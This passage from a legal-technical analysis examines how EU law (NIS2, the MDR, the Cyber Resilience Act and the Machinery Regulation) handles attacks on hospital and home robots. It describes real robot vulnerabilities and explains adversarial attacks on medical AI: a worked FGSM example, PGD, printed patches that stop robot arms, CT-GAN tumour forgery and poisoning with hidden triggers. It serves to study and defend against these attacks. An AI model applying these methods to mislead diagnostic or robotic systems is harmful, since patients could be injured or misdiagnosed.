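If the arm did injure the patient, the hospital would have to send its early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours. Under the MDR, the manufacturer would have to report an unexpected and serious injury immediately, and within 10 days at the latest (Article 87(5)). The CSIRT could therefore know about the attack more than a week before the device authority, while 40 other hospitals kept using the same model. If the incident amounted to a serious threat to public health, perhaps because the attacker could reach all 40 robots, the manufacturer's deadline would be two days (Article 87(4)).

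The MDR revision that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would narrow some of these gaps. It would explicitly include cybersecurity in Annex I and require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Manufacturers would then have to report some attacks before anyone's health was at risk. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the changes, the duty to report depends on actual or possible harm to health.

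### Who pays an injured patient

Neither NIS2 nor the MDR provides direct compensation for patients, so it has to come through national law. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja examined Danish law as it stood in 2022 and found that the simplest route to compensation does not involve the courts.

An injured patient can apply online to the Patient Compensation Association, which must gather the evidence itself. The patient qualifies if a failure of technical equipment most likely caused the injury, whether the failure was due to a hacker or a worn gear. Even if the attacker had erased every trace, the surgeon could testify that the robot moved by itself. The region that runs the hospital pays, or the insurer does if the hospital is private. Payments are comparable to what a court would award, and there are no court fees.

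This is very good for the patient, but the manufacturer pays nothing, so the scheme gives it no financial reason to make its robots safer. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also warn that if attacks became common, the authorities might stop treating them as equipment failures, or parliament might change the law.

#### Suing the manufacturer

The patient can instead sue the manufacturer for a defective product, even though the hospital bought the robot. Danish courts accepted this in 1960, in a case about oxygen machines. The patient has to prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. The manufacturer and the hospital hold the design documents and activity logs that would help prove this. Under Article 10(14) of the MDR, a device authority that believes a device has caused damage can help the patient obtain some of them.

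Without such evidence, the patient would have to rule out other explanations. Two cases suggest how a court might assess such a claim. In 1939, a farmer's cattle died after eating one company's treacle, while those that had not eaten it survived. The Supreme Court held the company liable although a vet could not prove poisoning. In 2003, a grower blamed deformed roses on a supplier's peat. The problem stopped when the grower changed the peat, but an expert found nothing wrong with the original peat and the claim failed. A patient would have a better chance if the surgeon's commands were correct and the robot had no mechanical fault.

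The patient could also sue the manufacturer for negligence, and the hospital's duties under NIS2 could then affect who pays. The manufacturer could argue that the attack succeeded because the hospital had neglected its network security. If the court agreed, the patient would have to start again with a claim against the hospital. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that takeovers through the network would be the hardest cases to win against a manufacturer, because the hospital controls the network.

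The 2015 experiment suggests that this is too favourable to manufacturers. The attackers used the network, but they succeeded because the robot did not check who was sending it commands, a flaw the hospital could not have corrected. If a similar flaw let an attacker into a commercial robot, a court should have little difficulty finding that the manufacturer shared the blame.

The manufacturer may escape liability if nothing it could reasonably have done would have prevented the injury. In a Danish case from 2011, a ship's captain failed to take proper precautions against Somali pirates, but the shipowner was not liable because the pirates would have captured the ship anyway. An attack by a foreign intelligence service might be comparable. The defence would be much weaker if the intruders had used a factory password, as the attackers did in Poland.

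Directive (EU) 2024/2853 also changes product liability law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" when deciding whether a product is defective (Article 7(2)(f)). A patient could then cite a breach of section 18.8 of the MDR's annex as evidence of a defect. The old rules will still apply to robots that hospitals already own, many of which will be in use for years.

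## Delivery robots and care robots that are not medical devices

Many robots that work around patients are not medical devices, so the MDR does not apply to them. Article 2(1) of the MDR covers products that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. A robot that carries medicines along a corridor has no such purpose. Robots that help people at home are harder to classify. A robotic arm sold to feed people who cannot use their hands is probably a medical device, but the same arm sold as a kitchen aid is not.

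### Five flaws in a hospital delivery robot

The TUG is a self-driving robot that carries medicines, meal trays and supplies around hospitals. It opens doors by radio, calls lifts over the network, and uses cameras and motion sensors to avoid people. Its maker, Aethon, is an American company owned by ST Engineering of Singapore. Thousands of TUGs operate in North America, Europe and Asia, according to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022). CISA's official advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, lists only the United States and East Asia, so it is unclear how many European hospitals had TUGs.

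Cynerio, which sells security products for hospital devices, found the flaws in late 2021 while working for a client hospital. A researcher noticed unusual network traffic that seemed to come from the lift and door sensors. The researcher traced it to the server that directs the robots, and from there reached maps of the hospital and pictures from the robots' cameras. The system ran its security checks in the user's web browser, and the server accepted whatever the browser sent. An attacker who bypassed the browser's checks could therefore give the server any command.

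Cynerio named the five flaws JekyllBot:5. The table gives CISA's severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What an attacker could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Take control of the robots through an open connection to the server | 9.8 |
| Create new administrators and change or delete existing users | 8.2 |
| Obtain users' passwords in scrambled form | 8.2 |
| Plant malicious code in the console's "Reports" page | 7.6 |
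| Run malicious code in a user's browser through the "Load" page | 7.6 |

The US National Vulnerability Database scores the worst flaw at only 8.1, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022), because it rates the attack as harder to carry out. Both scores measure the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability but not injury, so a flaw that lets an attacker drive a heavy robot into a patient scores no higher than a similar flaw in an office server.

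An attacker could have crashed the robots into people, opened the robots' medicine drawers, cancelled deliveries or kept the lifts busy. The researchers did not try most of this because it would have been dangerous. Their client had not connected its robots to the internet, but the researchers found several hospitals that had, and they could control those hospitals' robots from their laboratory. CISA knew of no public exploit for the flaws.

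Cynerio reported the flaws through CISA, and Aethon fixed them in version 24 of the server software before the announcement in April 2022. Aethon also checked that every site had an active firewall. Some hospitals needed new firmware and an updated operating system. The repair went well, but it depended on a researcher happening to notice the traffic and on the manufacturer being able to reach all its customers.

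### Flaws in humanoid and four-legged robots

More recent flaws affect robots that people could one day use at home. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot accepted the first set-up messages over Bluetooth from anyone nearby. Unitree's cloud service then gave the robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the robot's Wi-Fi settings, where a software error let them run their own code on the computer that controls the robot's movement.

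Laflamme thinks the attack can spread from one G1 to the next, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July. It released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested the update, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

A year earlier, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had described another attack through the G1's Bluetooth set-up. Every unit used the same built-in encryption keys, so someone who extracted them from one robot could attack the others. The researchers also found that the G1 sent data from its sensors to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator, which they consider a violation of the GDPR. They nevertheless called the robot's security architecture the most mature they had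 seen in commercial robotics.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, had a simpler flaw. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in, according to *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. In early December, the advisory still listed no fix.

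Slow repairs seem to be common. That month, the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of robot flaws. It has 255 entries specific to robots, and only 127 of them have confirmed evidence of a fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix is 90 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because some manufacturers may have repaired flaws without announcing it and researchers do not choose the robots they examine at random.

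### NIS2 in the hospital

If the hospital with 600 staff bought a fleet of TUGs, its duties under NIS2 would cover the robots, their server and the lift and door controls connected to it, just as they cover its surgical robot. The duties would apply even though the TUGs have no medical purpose.

The hospital could have prevented much of the danger from JekyllBot:5 by keeping the server off the internet, putting the robots on a separate network and installing version 24 promptly. These steps all fall within the ten measures in Article 21(2). A firewall at the edge of the hospital's network would not have been enough, because Cynerio found that someone with a laptop inside the hospital could also take control of the robots. The robots probably could not run ordinary security software, so the hospital would have had to monitor their network traffic. Only Aethon could fix the server's misplaced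 reliance on the browser.

As with the surgical robot, the hospital would have to report an attack that seriously injured a patient. It might also have to report a break-in by well-meaning researchers, because the definition of an incident does not depend on the intruder's motives, and someone who can steer a robot from outside could cause considerable damage.

### NIS2 in a private home

Suppose a home care company with 30 employees and a turnover of €1.5 million leases humanoid robots to 40 elderly customers. The robots fetch things, remind the customers to eat and let relatives check on them by video. A company outside the EU makes the robots.

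The care company is too small for NIS2. The exceptions in Article 2(2) that bring some small organisations under the directive are unlikely to apply, because the company is not the only provider of an essential service and its failure would not seriously affect public health.

The company might be outside NIS2 even if it grew to 600 employees. Neither annex lists social care, and a company that only helps people wash, dress and eat is even less likely than a nursing home to count as a healthcare provider. If it also employed nurses to give injections, it would probably count as a healthcare provider, and once it was large enough, its NIS2 duties would cover the robots too.

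Nobody else in the arrangement has to protect the robot under NIS2:

- The customer is a private individual, not an organisation of a type listed in the annexes.
- The internet provider has duties, but only for its own network and services.
- A cloud company that stores the robot's data may have duties for its data centres, but not for the robot's software.
- A local council that pays for the care is covered only if the member state has extended NIS2 to local government (Article 2(5)), and it would not necessarily be responsible for a contractor's robots.

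If an attacker made one of these robots knock over its user, NIS2 would not require anyone to tell the CSIRT, though the care company could report the attack voluntarily under Article 30. The hospital, using an identical robot, would have a security team, a 24-hour reporting deadline and an authority that could order improvements. Yet the person at home may be in more danger, because she may be alone with the robot and unable to reach its off switch.

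The GDPR gives her some indirect protection. The care company has to secure the personal data it processes (GDPR, Article 32), and a robot with a camera in someone's bedroom collects a lot of it. Strong passwords and prompt updates protect the robot's movements as well as its video. But the GDPR would do nothing to make an equally heavy robot safer if it stored no personal data.

### When NIS2 binds the robot's maker

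Robot makers can have their own duties under NIS2. Annex II includes manufacturers of machinery, which covers industrial robots, and manufacturers of electronic and electrical equipment. A European robot maker with 80 employees would therefore normally be an important entity, whichever of these categories its products belonged to, while a start-up with 20 employees would not.

As with medical device manufacturers, the duty probably covers the systems the company uses, not the design of its products. It would still help against attacks like the one on the G1, because the cloud service that gave out the robots' keys was the manufacturer's own system. A European manufacturer in the same position would have to secure that service. The error in the robot's Wi-Fi software would fall under product law.

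Location also limits the reach of NIS2. Under Article 26(1), a manufacturer generally comes under the authority of the member state where it is established. Article 26(3) requires certain foreign digital businesses to appoint a representative in the EU if they offer services there, but this duty does not extend to machinery manufacturers. NIS2 therefore has little effect on a foreign robot maker without an EU establishment. Such a company might need a representative if it maintained robots for European hospitals remotely, because it could then be a managed service provider.

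### The argument for treating safety and security together

The legal scholars Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler argued in 2021 that EU law was badly suited to care robots because it governed physical safety and cybersecurity separately. They noted that care robots are in close contact with children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so a security failure can hurt someone directly. EU law had no rules specifically for robots. Product safety laws dealt with physical hazards, while the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up voluntary certification that could have covered robots but included no specific requirements for cyber-physical systems.

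Under these rules, a manufacturer could test a robot's brakes, show that its arm stopped when it touched a person, and sell the robot as safe. A separate and largely voluntary system covered whether an attacker could switch off the touch sensor. Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler concluded that lawmakers should treat cybersecurity as an inseparable part of safety.

Separate laws make some sense, because a mechanical engineer may know little about encryption, and most connected products, such as smartwatches, cannot crush anyone's hand. But a robot's brakes are only as safe as the software that controls them, so somebody has to consider both together. JekyllBot:5, which became public a year later, supports the criticism, because the TUG's server accepted commands from unauthorised people even though the robot had motion sensors that kept it from bumping into anyone.

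Since then, the EU has adopted two product laws that bear on the problem.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software whose expected use involves a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network (Budapest Business Journal, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). It also covers certain remote data processing that a product depends on, which would probably include a cloud service like Unitree's. Article 2(2) excludes devices regulated by the MDR. The Act therefore covers connected delivery robots and home care robots that are not medical devices, whoever uses them and however small their maker is.

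Annex I sets out the essential requirements. Several of them correspond closely to the flaws described above:

- The manufacturer must protect the robot against unauthorised access, for example by authentication. The TUG's server and the Vision 60 would have failed this test.
- It must protect the integrity of commands, programs and settings, so that nobody can alter them without permission.
- It must sell the robot with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities.
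- It must repair vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge.

This requirement covers only "known" vulnerabilities, so selling the G1 with the error in its Wi-Fi software would not breach it if nobody had yet discovered the error. The manufacturer would have to fix the error once it was discovered. Article 13(8) requires this support for at least five years, or longer if the product is expected to be used for longer. The period can be shorter only if people are likely to use the product for less than five years.

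The act also addresses part of Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler's criticism. Under Article 13(2), manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks and minimise the impact of incidents, "including in relation to the health and safety of users". However, most robots will not need an independent certificate, because the act reserves stricter procedures for listed products such as smart locks and baby monitors. Manufacturers of other products may assess their own work (Article 32), and a company that overlooked a flaw in its design could easily overlook it again in its assessment.

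The care company could have duties under this act even though it has none under NIS2. If it bought the robots directly from a foreign manufacturer and was the first to supply them in the EU, it would probably be an importer. From December 2027, it would have to check that the manufacturer had assessed the robots and supplied the required documents (Article 19). A company with 30 employees could check these documents, but it would not be able to check the robots' code.

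#### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duties took effect on schedule on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The deadlines, listed in The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), are 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, and within a month for an incident.

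The manufacturer must also inform affected users (Article 14(8)). This helps the elderly customer, who has no security team to discover the problem, if the message reaches her and she understands it. It also helps hospitals, which would otherwise have to negotiate such a duty in their contracts.

The reporting duty depends on evidence that someone has maliciously exploited the vulnerability. CISA knew of no public exploits for JekyllBot:5, so a similar discovery today would not by itself require a report. The researchers would tell the manufacturer about the flaw, but its customers might not hear about it until a fix was ready. There is good reason to wait, since early publicity can help attackers.

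The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 64). For a robot maker with a turnover of €40 million, 2.5 per cent is €1 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, comes closer to what Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler wanted because it puts security into a safety law. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, on "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to design machines so that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interference with that software. Section 1.2.1 requires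 control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard.

This means the manufacturer of a delivery robot must now consider hazards caused by attacks, such as a false command that could drive the robot into a patient, alongside hazards such as brake failure. The evidence of interference would also help a hospital tell an attack from a malfunction, which was difficult at the Polish heating plant.

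Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, calls the regulation a necessary update and notes that it also covers robot autonomy, self-evolving behaviour and interaction with people. An independent body will have to assess some machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning, which partly addresses the earlier complaint about certification. Most other robot makers can still assess their own products.

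The regulation may not protect people who use robots at home. Article 2(2) excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as robot vacuum cleaners, if they come under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. The exclusion might also cover a humanoid that fetches and carries in a private house, although a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that it covers a robot designed to lift people out of bed. If the exclusion applies, the Cyber Resilience Act still covers the robot's security, but the regulation's rules linking security to mechanical safety do not apply.

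#### The date of application

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the EU corrected several miscalculated dates in July 2023, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Cyprus's labour inspectorate still used the old date in October 2026, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026).

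Manufacturers wanted a longer delay for the cybersecurity provisions. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) called for moving them to December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Otherwise, companies would have to do compliance work twice within eleven months, with too few experts. The planned European standard on protection against corruption was also late, so manufacturers had little detailed guidance. These complaints are reasonable, but a delay would have let manufacturers sell robots for almost another year without meeting the new requirements.

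The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 without moving the January date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under the amendment, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Robots already in use

Both laws mainly concern new products. The relevant date is the one on which the manufacturer or importer first supplies the individual robot, not the model's launch date. A delivery robot supplied on 10 December 2027 could therefore lawfully lack protections that the Cyber Resilience Act requires in a robot of the same model supplied two days later.

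| Law | New robots | Older robots |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | From 11 September 2026 | The same duty applies (Article 69(3)) |
| Cyber Resilience Act: other duties | From 11 December 2027 | Only after a substantial modification from that date (Article 69(2)) |

The maker of a robot sold in 2023 must therefore report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require the maker to fix it. TUGs have been on the market since 2004, and hospitals tend to keep expensive machines for years, so this gap may last well into the 2030s.

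Two other laws provide some protection for newer robots in the meantime. Since 1 August 2025, rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required most new internet-connected wireless products to avoid harming networks and, where relevant, to protect personal data and prevent fraud. These rules do not cover a robot's movements. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, is more relevant. Article 6(1)(g) includes protection against "malicious third parties" among the factors for judging whether a product is safe, if an attack could affect its safety. The regulation also covers products that consumers use as part of a service, so it could apply to the leased robots where no more specific law deals with the risk. But Article 6(1)(g) gives no technical detail, and an authority would probably apply it only after someone had reported a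 dangerous robot.

If the maker of an older robot will not fix a flaw, NIS2 still requires the hospital to manage the risk, by isolating the robot or taking it out of service. The home care company could do the same, but its main reasons would be its contract with the customer, the GDPR and the prospect of a claim for damages.

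## Inputs crafted to mislead medical AI

The flaws in the TUG and the G1 were programming mistakes, which their makers could correct with an update. Adversarial inputs exploit the way a machine-learning model turns an image into a decision, which is much harder to repair. An attacker may also be able to use them without breaking into a system.

### How a small change misleads a model

A model that classifies scans uses parameters learned from examples to combine the brightness of every pixel into a score for each possible diagnosis. During training, a formula called a loss function measures the error in each answer, and the computer adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can use the same procedure to increase the error by adjusting the pixels instead of the parameters.

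The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, credit to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image.
- y is the correct answer, such as "tumour".
- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- J is the loss function, which gives a higher number the further the model's answer is from y.
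- ∇ₓ J is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the error grows as the pixel gets brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction: +1 if brightening the pixel increases the error, −1 if darkening it does, and 0 if neither does.
- ε (epsilon) is the size limit. No pixel changes by more than this amount.

Suppose a very simple model uses only four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.6, adds up the results, and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. A patient who has a tumour gets a scan with the pixel values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3:

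(0.5 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.5) − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.11

The model correctly reports a tumour. To make it wrong, the attacker has to lower the total, so the formula darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones. If ε is 0.1, the new values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4:

(0.5 × 0.5) − (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.4) − (0.6 × 0.4) = −0.07

The model now reports no tumour. The total fell by 0.18, which is ε times the sum of the weights with their signs ignored (1.8). This sum grows with the number of pixels, so large images are easier to attack. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If every weight had a size of 0.01, changing each pixel by one of the 255 steps between black and white would move the total by almost 2, and nobody would see the difference. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by less than 0.01, because most of the changes would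 cancel out. Real models are not this simple, but many respond to such small changes in a similar way.

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within ε. Ghosh's team took 300 steps of 1/255 each and set ε at 16/255, or about 6 per cent of the range from black to white.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, which are needed to calculate the gradient. Without them, the attacker can mount a black-box attack by either crafting the image on a different model, hoping that it also misleads the target, or sending the target many images and learning from its answers.

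The formula suits an image already in a computer, where the attacker can change every pixel. To mislead a robot's camera, an attacker can instead put a printed pattern, or patch, in front of it. The pattern may be easy to see, so *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) limits the patch's area instead of the change to each pixel. Another method, called poisoning, corrupts the examples the model learns from, so the model may give wrong answers about genuine images.

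### The experiments of 2019

Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to doctors' attention in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). In the experiments behind it, they built models to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. The models classified about nine in ten unaltered images correctly, but accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers altered the images using projected gradient descent (PGD) with full knowledge of the models' parameters.

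The motive for misleading medical AI is probably money. For example, a clinic might alter an image so that an insurer's model approves payment for an operation. A law like NIS2 is poorly suited to this case because it treats the healthcare provider as the defender. Access controls do little to stop a doctor who is entitled to handle the image.

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a model to add realistic lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who read the altered scans diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of those with fake tumours and found no cancer in 94 per cent of those with tumours removed. After they learned of the tampering, the fake tumours still misled them 60 per cent of the time and the removals 87 per cent. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also connected a small device to its scanner's network and intercepted unencrypted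 scans.

A radiologist who checks the model's answer is a good defence against the first kind of attack, because the tumour is still visible. Against the second kind, the radiologist needs other evidence, such as an earlier scan or a biopsy.

### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, and they are still vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary models of this kind answered 95 per cent of medical questions correctly with clean images but only about 25 per cent under a PGD attack, roughly the score expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

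The researchers' own model used two defences and kept 84.45 per cent accuracy under the same attack, a large improvement, though it still got about one answer in six wrong. Adversarial training includes attacked images among the training examples, so that the model learns to answer them correctly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to copies of the image and combines the model's answers, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain total size can alter the result. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as a forged tumour.

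Ghosh and colleagues attacked six vision-language models without using their parameters. They used four publicly available image models to craft changes to the backgrounds of 1,000 medical images, leaving the area that matters for the diagnosis untouched. A language model scored each attack from 0 to 1, with high scores for wrong but plausible diagnoses. The attack scored 0.79 and 0.75 against two general models and 0.68 against a medical one, but only 0.39 against another medical model and just under 0.5 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the changes were held to a tighter limit of 4/255, the score against one of the general models fell from 0.74 to 0.43, so making the changes harder to notice also makes the attack less effective. The Gemini result may not hold for the newer models Google has since released.

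Misleading words can have a similar effect. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed significantly worse on misleading inputs, especially false captions. Aloe-Vision models with robustness training handled these inputs better than those without it, and did almost as well on ordinary questions. The training used one set of images but also helped with other specialities and types of scan. Such robustness would be useful even without attackers, since a doctor can attach the wrong description to an X-ray by mistake.

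### Robots that a pattern can stop

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", into the robot's next movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) created patches that look like ordinary pictures to disrupt these models. While a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, they placed a printed patch in the camera's view, and the arm stopped. It carried on when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

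In simulation, Han's team used a crafted patch to make a model called OpenVLA fail 86 per cent of its tasks, without using the model's parameters. The model failed 23.5 per cent of the tasks with no patch and 39.5 per cent with a harmless picture in the same place, so the crafted pattern itself accounts for roughly half of the failures. In a white-box test, where the attacker can use the parameters, patches covering 1 per cent of the image or less had a modest effect, but the failure rate was 77 per cent when they covered 2 per cent of the image and 99 per cent when they covered 5 per cent.

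Simple filters hardly helped. Even after heavy image compression, OpenVLA failed 90 per cent of the time. The black-box attack needed about 205,000 queries to the model for each patch, so a supplier could make it much harder by limiting or monitoring queries, unless the attacker has a copy of the model.

Attackers may not need to know much about the robot's task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used only the first part of a robot's run to make patches that still disrupted the rest, both in simulation and on real robots. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a patch on one model and used it against others. They could make the robot fail to handle a chosen object by placing the patch under it. In simulation, one model not used to design the patch succeeded at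 99 per cent of its tasks without a patch, 92 per cent with a random pattern and 42 per cent with their patch. However, the simulated patch was 25 centimetres wide, so it would be hard to hide on an operating table.

Jin and colleagues tested three surgical models that had learned to remove pieces of dead tissue. Random noise in the video hardly affected the models, but changes calculated with projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced their success rate to zero. Calculating the PGD changes took up to 4.6 seconds per image, which is too slow for an operation. A small model trained in advance to imitate changes in lighting needed less than 8 milliseconds and also reduced the success rate to zero. Each result comes from only ten trials.

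This evidence comes from experimental robots. A hospital would not buy a robot that fails a quarter of its tasks even when nobody is attacking it, and a cautious manufacturer would not build one that depends on a single camera. Separate sensors can stop a robot before it hits someone, and limits on force and speed work whatever the model outputs. These protections reduce the danger but do not make the model more robust.

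### Poisoned training data

Biasin and colleagues write that poisoning is widely regarded as the most significant weakness of systems that learn from data. They cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers added malicious examples to healthcare datasets and reduced the resulting models' accuracy by up to 24 per cent. Biasin and colleagues knew of no successful attack of this kind outside research.

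A hospital that tests a model on its own scans before using it would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy. A more careful attacker could teach the model to make a mistake only when an image contains a particular mark, called a trigger. If one in 10,000 of the hospital's scans contained the mark, a test on 500 scans would have about a 5 per cent chance of including a marked scan. Even if it did include one, the mistake would look like an ordinary error.

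### Three attacks under NIS2

Suppose the hospital with 600 staff uses a model to find tumours in lung scans. It also has a robot that delivers medicines using a camera and a vision-language-action model. In the first attack, an intruder alters a scan in the hospital's archive so that the tumour model misses a tumour. In the second, a visitor sticks a printed pattern to a wall, and the robot stops or goes the wrong way. In the third, the hospital buys a tumour model without knowing that someone has poisoned the supplier's training data. The table shows how NIS2 most likely applies to each attack.

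| | Altered scan | Pattern on the wall | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an incident for the hospital? | Yes | Probably if the robot stops; debatable if it goes the wrong way | Debatable |
| Does Article 21 require protection? | Yes | Probably, but no listed measure names the risk | Yes, mainly through checks on the supplier |
| Must the hospital report it? | Yes, if it could seriously harm the patient | Only if it is an incident and the possible harm is serious | Only if it is an incident and the possible harm is serious |
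| Would anyone notice? | Perhaps, from access logs or an earlier copy | Staff would notice the robot's behaviour but perhaps not the cause | Probably not until the supplier gave a warning |

#### The altered scan

This case is straightforward because the intruder has compromised the integrity of stored data, and the aim of misleading a model makes no difference. Similarly, Biasin and colleagues consider an event relevant under both the MDR and the proposal for NIS2 if an attacker falsifies a heart sensor's readings and the doctor therefore fails to treat the patient. Altering a surgical robot's video as it crosses a network, as in Jin's scenario, would be an incident for the same reason.

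A missed cancer is considerable damage to a person, so the hospital would have to report the attack. The alteration would also be a personal data breach under the GDPR. But the changes may be invisible, and the hospital cannot report an attack it has not discovered. The scanner could digitally sign each scan so that a later check would reveal any changes, though this does not help if an attacker alters the scan before the scanner signs it. Signing falls under the cryptography measures in Article 21(2)(h) of the NIS 2 Directive.

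#### The pattern on the wall

The argument against calling this an incident is that nobody altered any data and the software performed the calculation its designers intended. Biasin and colleagues treat adversarial inputs separately from the cyberattacks they discuss, and mention such inputs as a cause of malfunctions and wrong decisions.

However, the definition also covers the services that a system offers. If the pattern stops the robot, as it did in Han's experiment, the delivery service becomes unavailable, which is enough for an incident even though all the data are correct. The case is harder to classify if the robot keeps moving but goes the wrong way. The most plausible argument is that this compromises integrity, which NIS2 does not define. If integrity means only that nobody has improperly altered the data, it is not compromised. But recital 79 refers to the ISO/IEC 27000 series,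 which defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". On that definition, a false instruction to the robot's wheels lacks integrity even if nobody altered it.

NIS2's broad definition of an incident covers accidents as well as attacks, so every tumour that a model missed might count as one, and a hospital could have to report hundreds of ordinary errors. A narrower reading would require an event that disturbs the system's normal operation. This would exclude the errors of a model that misses 5 per cent of tumours, as its supplier said it would, but still cover a robot that goes wherever a stranger's poster directs it. The narrower reading seems better, though no known judgment of the Court of Justice confirms it.

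The duty to protect the robot is easier to establish because it applies even if no incident has happened. Article 21(1) requires the hospital to manage risks to the security of its systems, and Article 6(2) defines security as the ability to resist events that "may compromise" data or services. Article 6(15) defines a vulnerability to include any "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which describes a model's weakness to adversarial patches rather well. Article 21(2) also protects the systems' "physical environment", and the wall in front of a camera is part of the robot's environment. A sceptic could object that the article protects this environment only "from incidents", which leads back to the original question.

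None of the ten measures mentions the robustness of models, so the hospital has to work out what is proportionate. It cannot retrain the robot's model, and checking every poster in the building would be disproportionate. It could ask the manufacturer for the results of tests with adversarial patches, require a second type of sensor, and make sure staff can stop the robot by hand. This may be enough for a robot that carries meals, but a surgical robot would need much stronger protection because a single wrong movement could injure the patient.

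The hospital's duty to report the attack also depends on the harm it could have caused. A robot that blocks a corridor for ten minutes has not caused severe disruption, but if it could have driven into a patient at speed, the hospital may have to report the incident even if the robot missed. If a nurse removes the pattern before the robot passes, the event is a "near miss" under Article 6(5), which the hospital may report voluntarily.

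Staff would see the robot stop but might not connect this with a picture on the wall, especially if it looked ordinary. Once someone took the picture down, the robot would work again, and a technician would find no intruder in the logs and no fault in the machine. Saved camera footage might be the only evidence, so the hospital would have good reason to keep some, although footage of patients creates privacy risks.

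#### The poisoned model

The attacker compromised the integrity of the training data at the supplier, perhaps a year before the hospital bought the model. The hospital received exactly the file that the supplier meant to send. The case resembles SolarWinds in this respect, except that the malicious part is spread across millions of parameters rather than contained in a piece of code that an expert could find and read.

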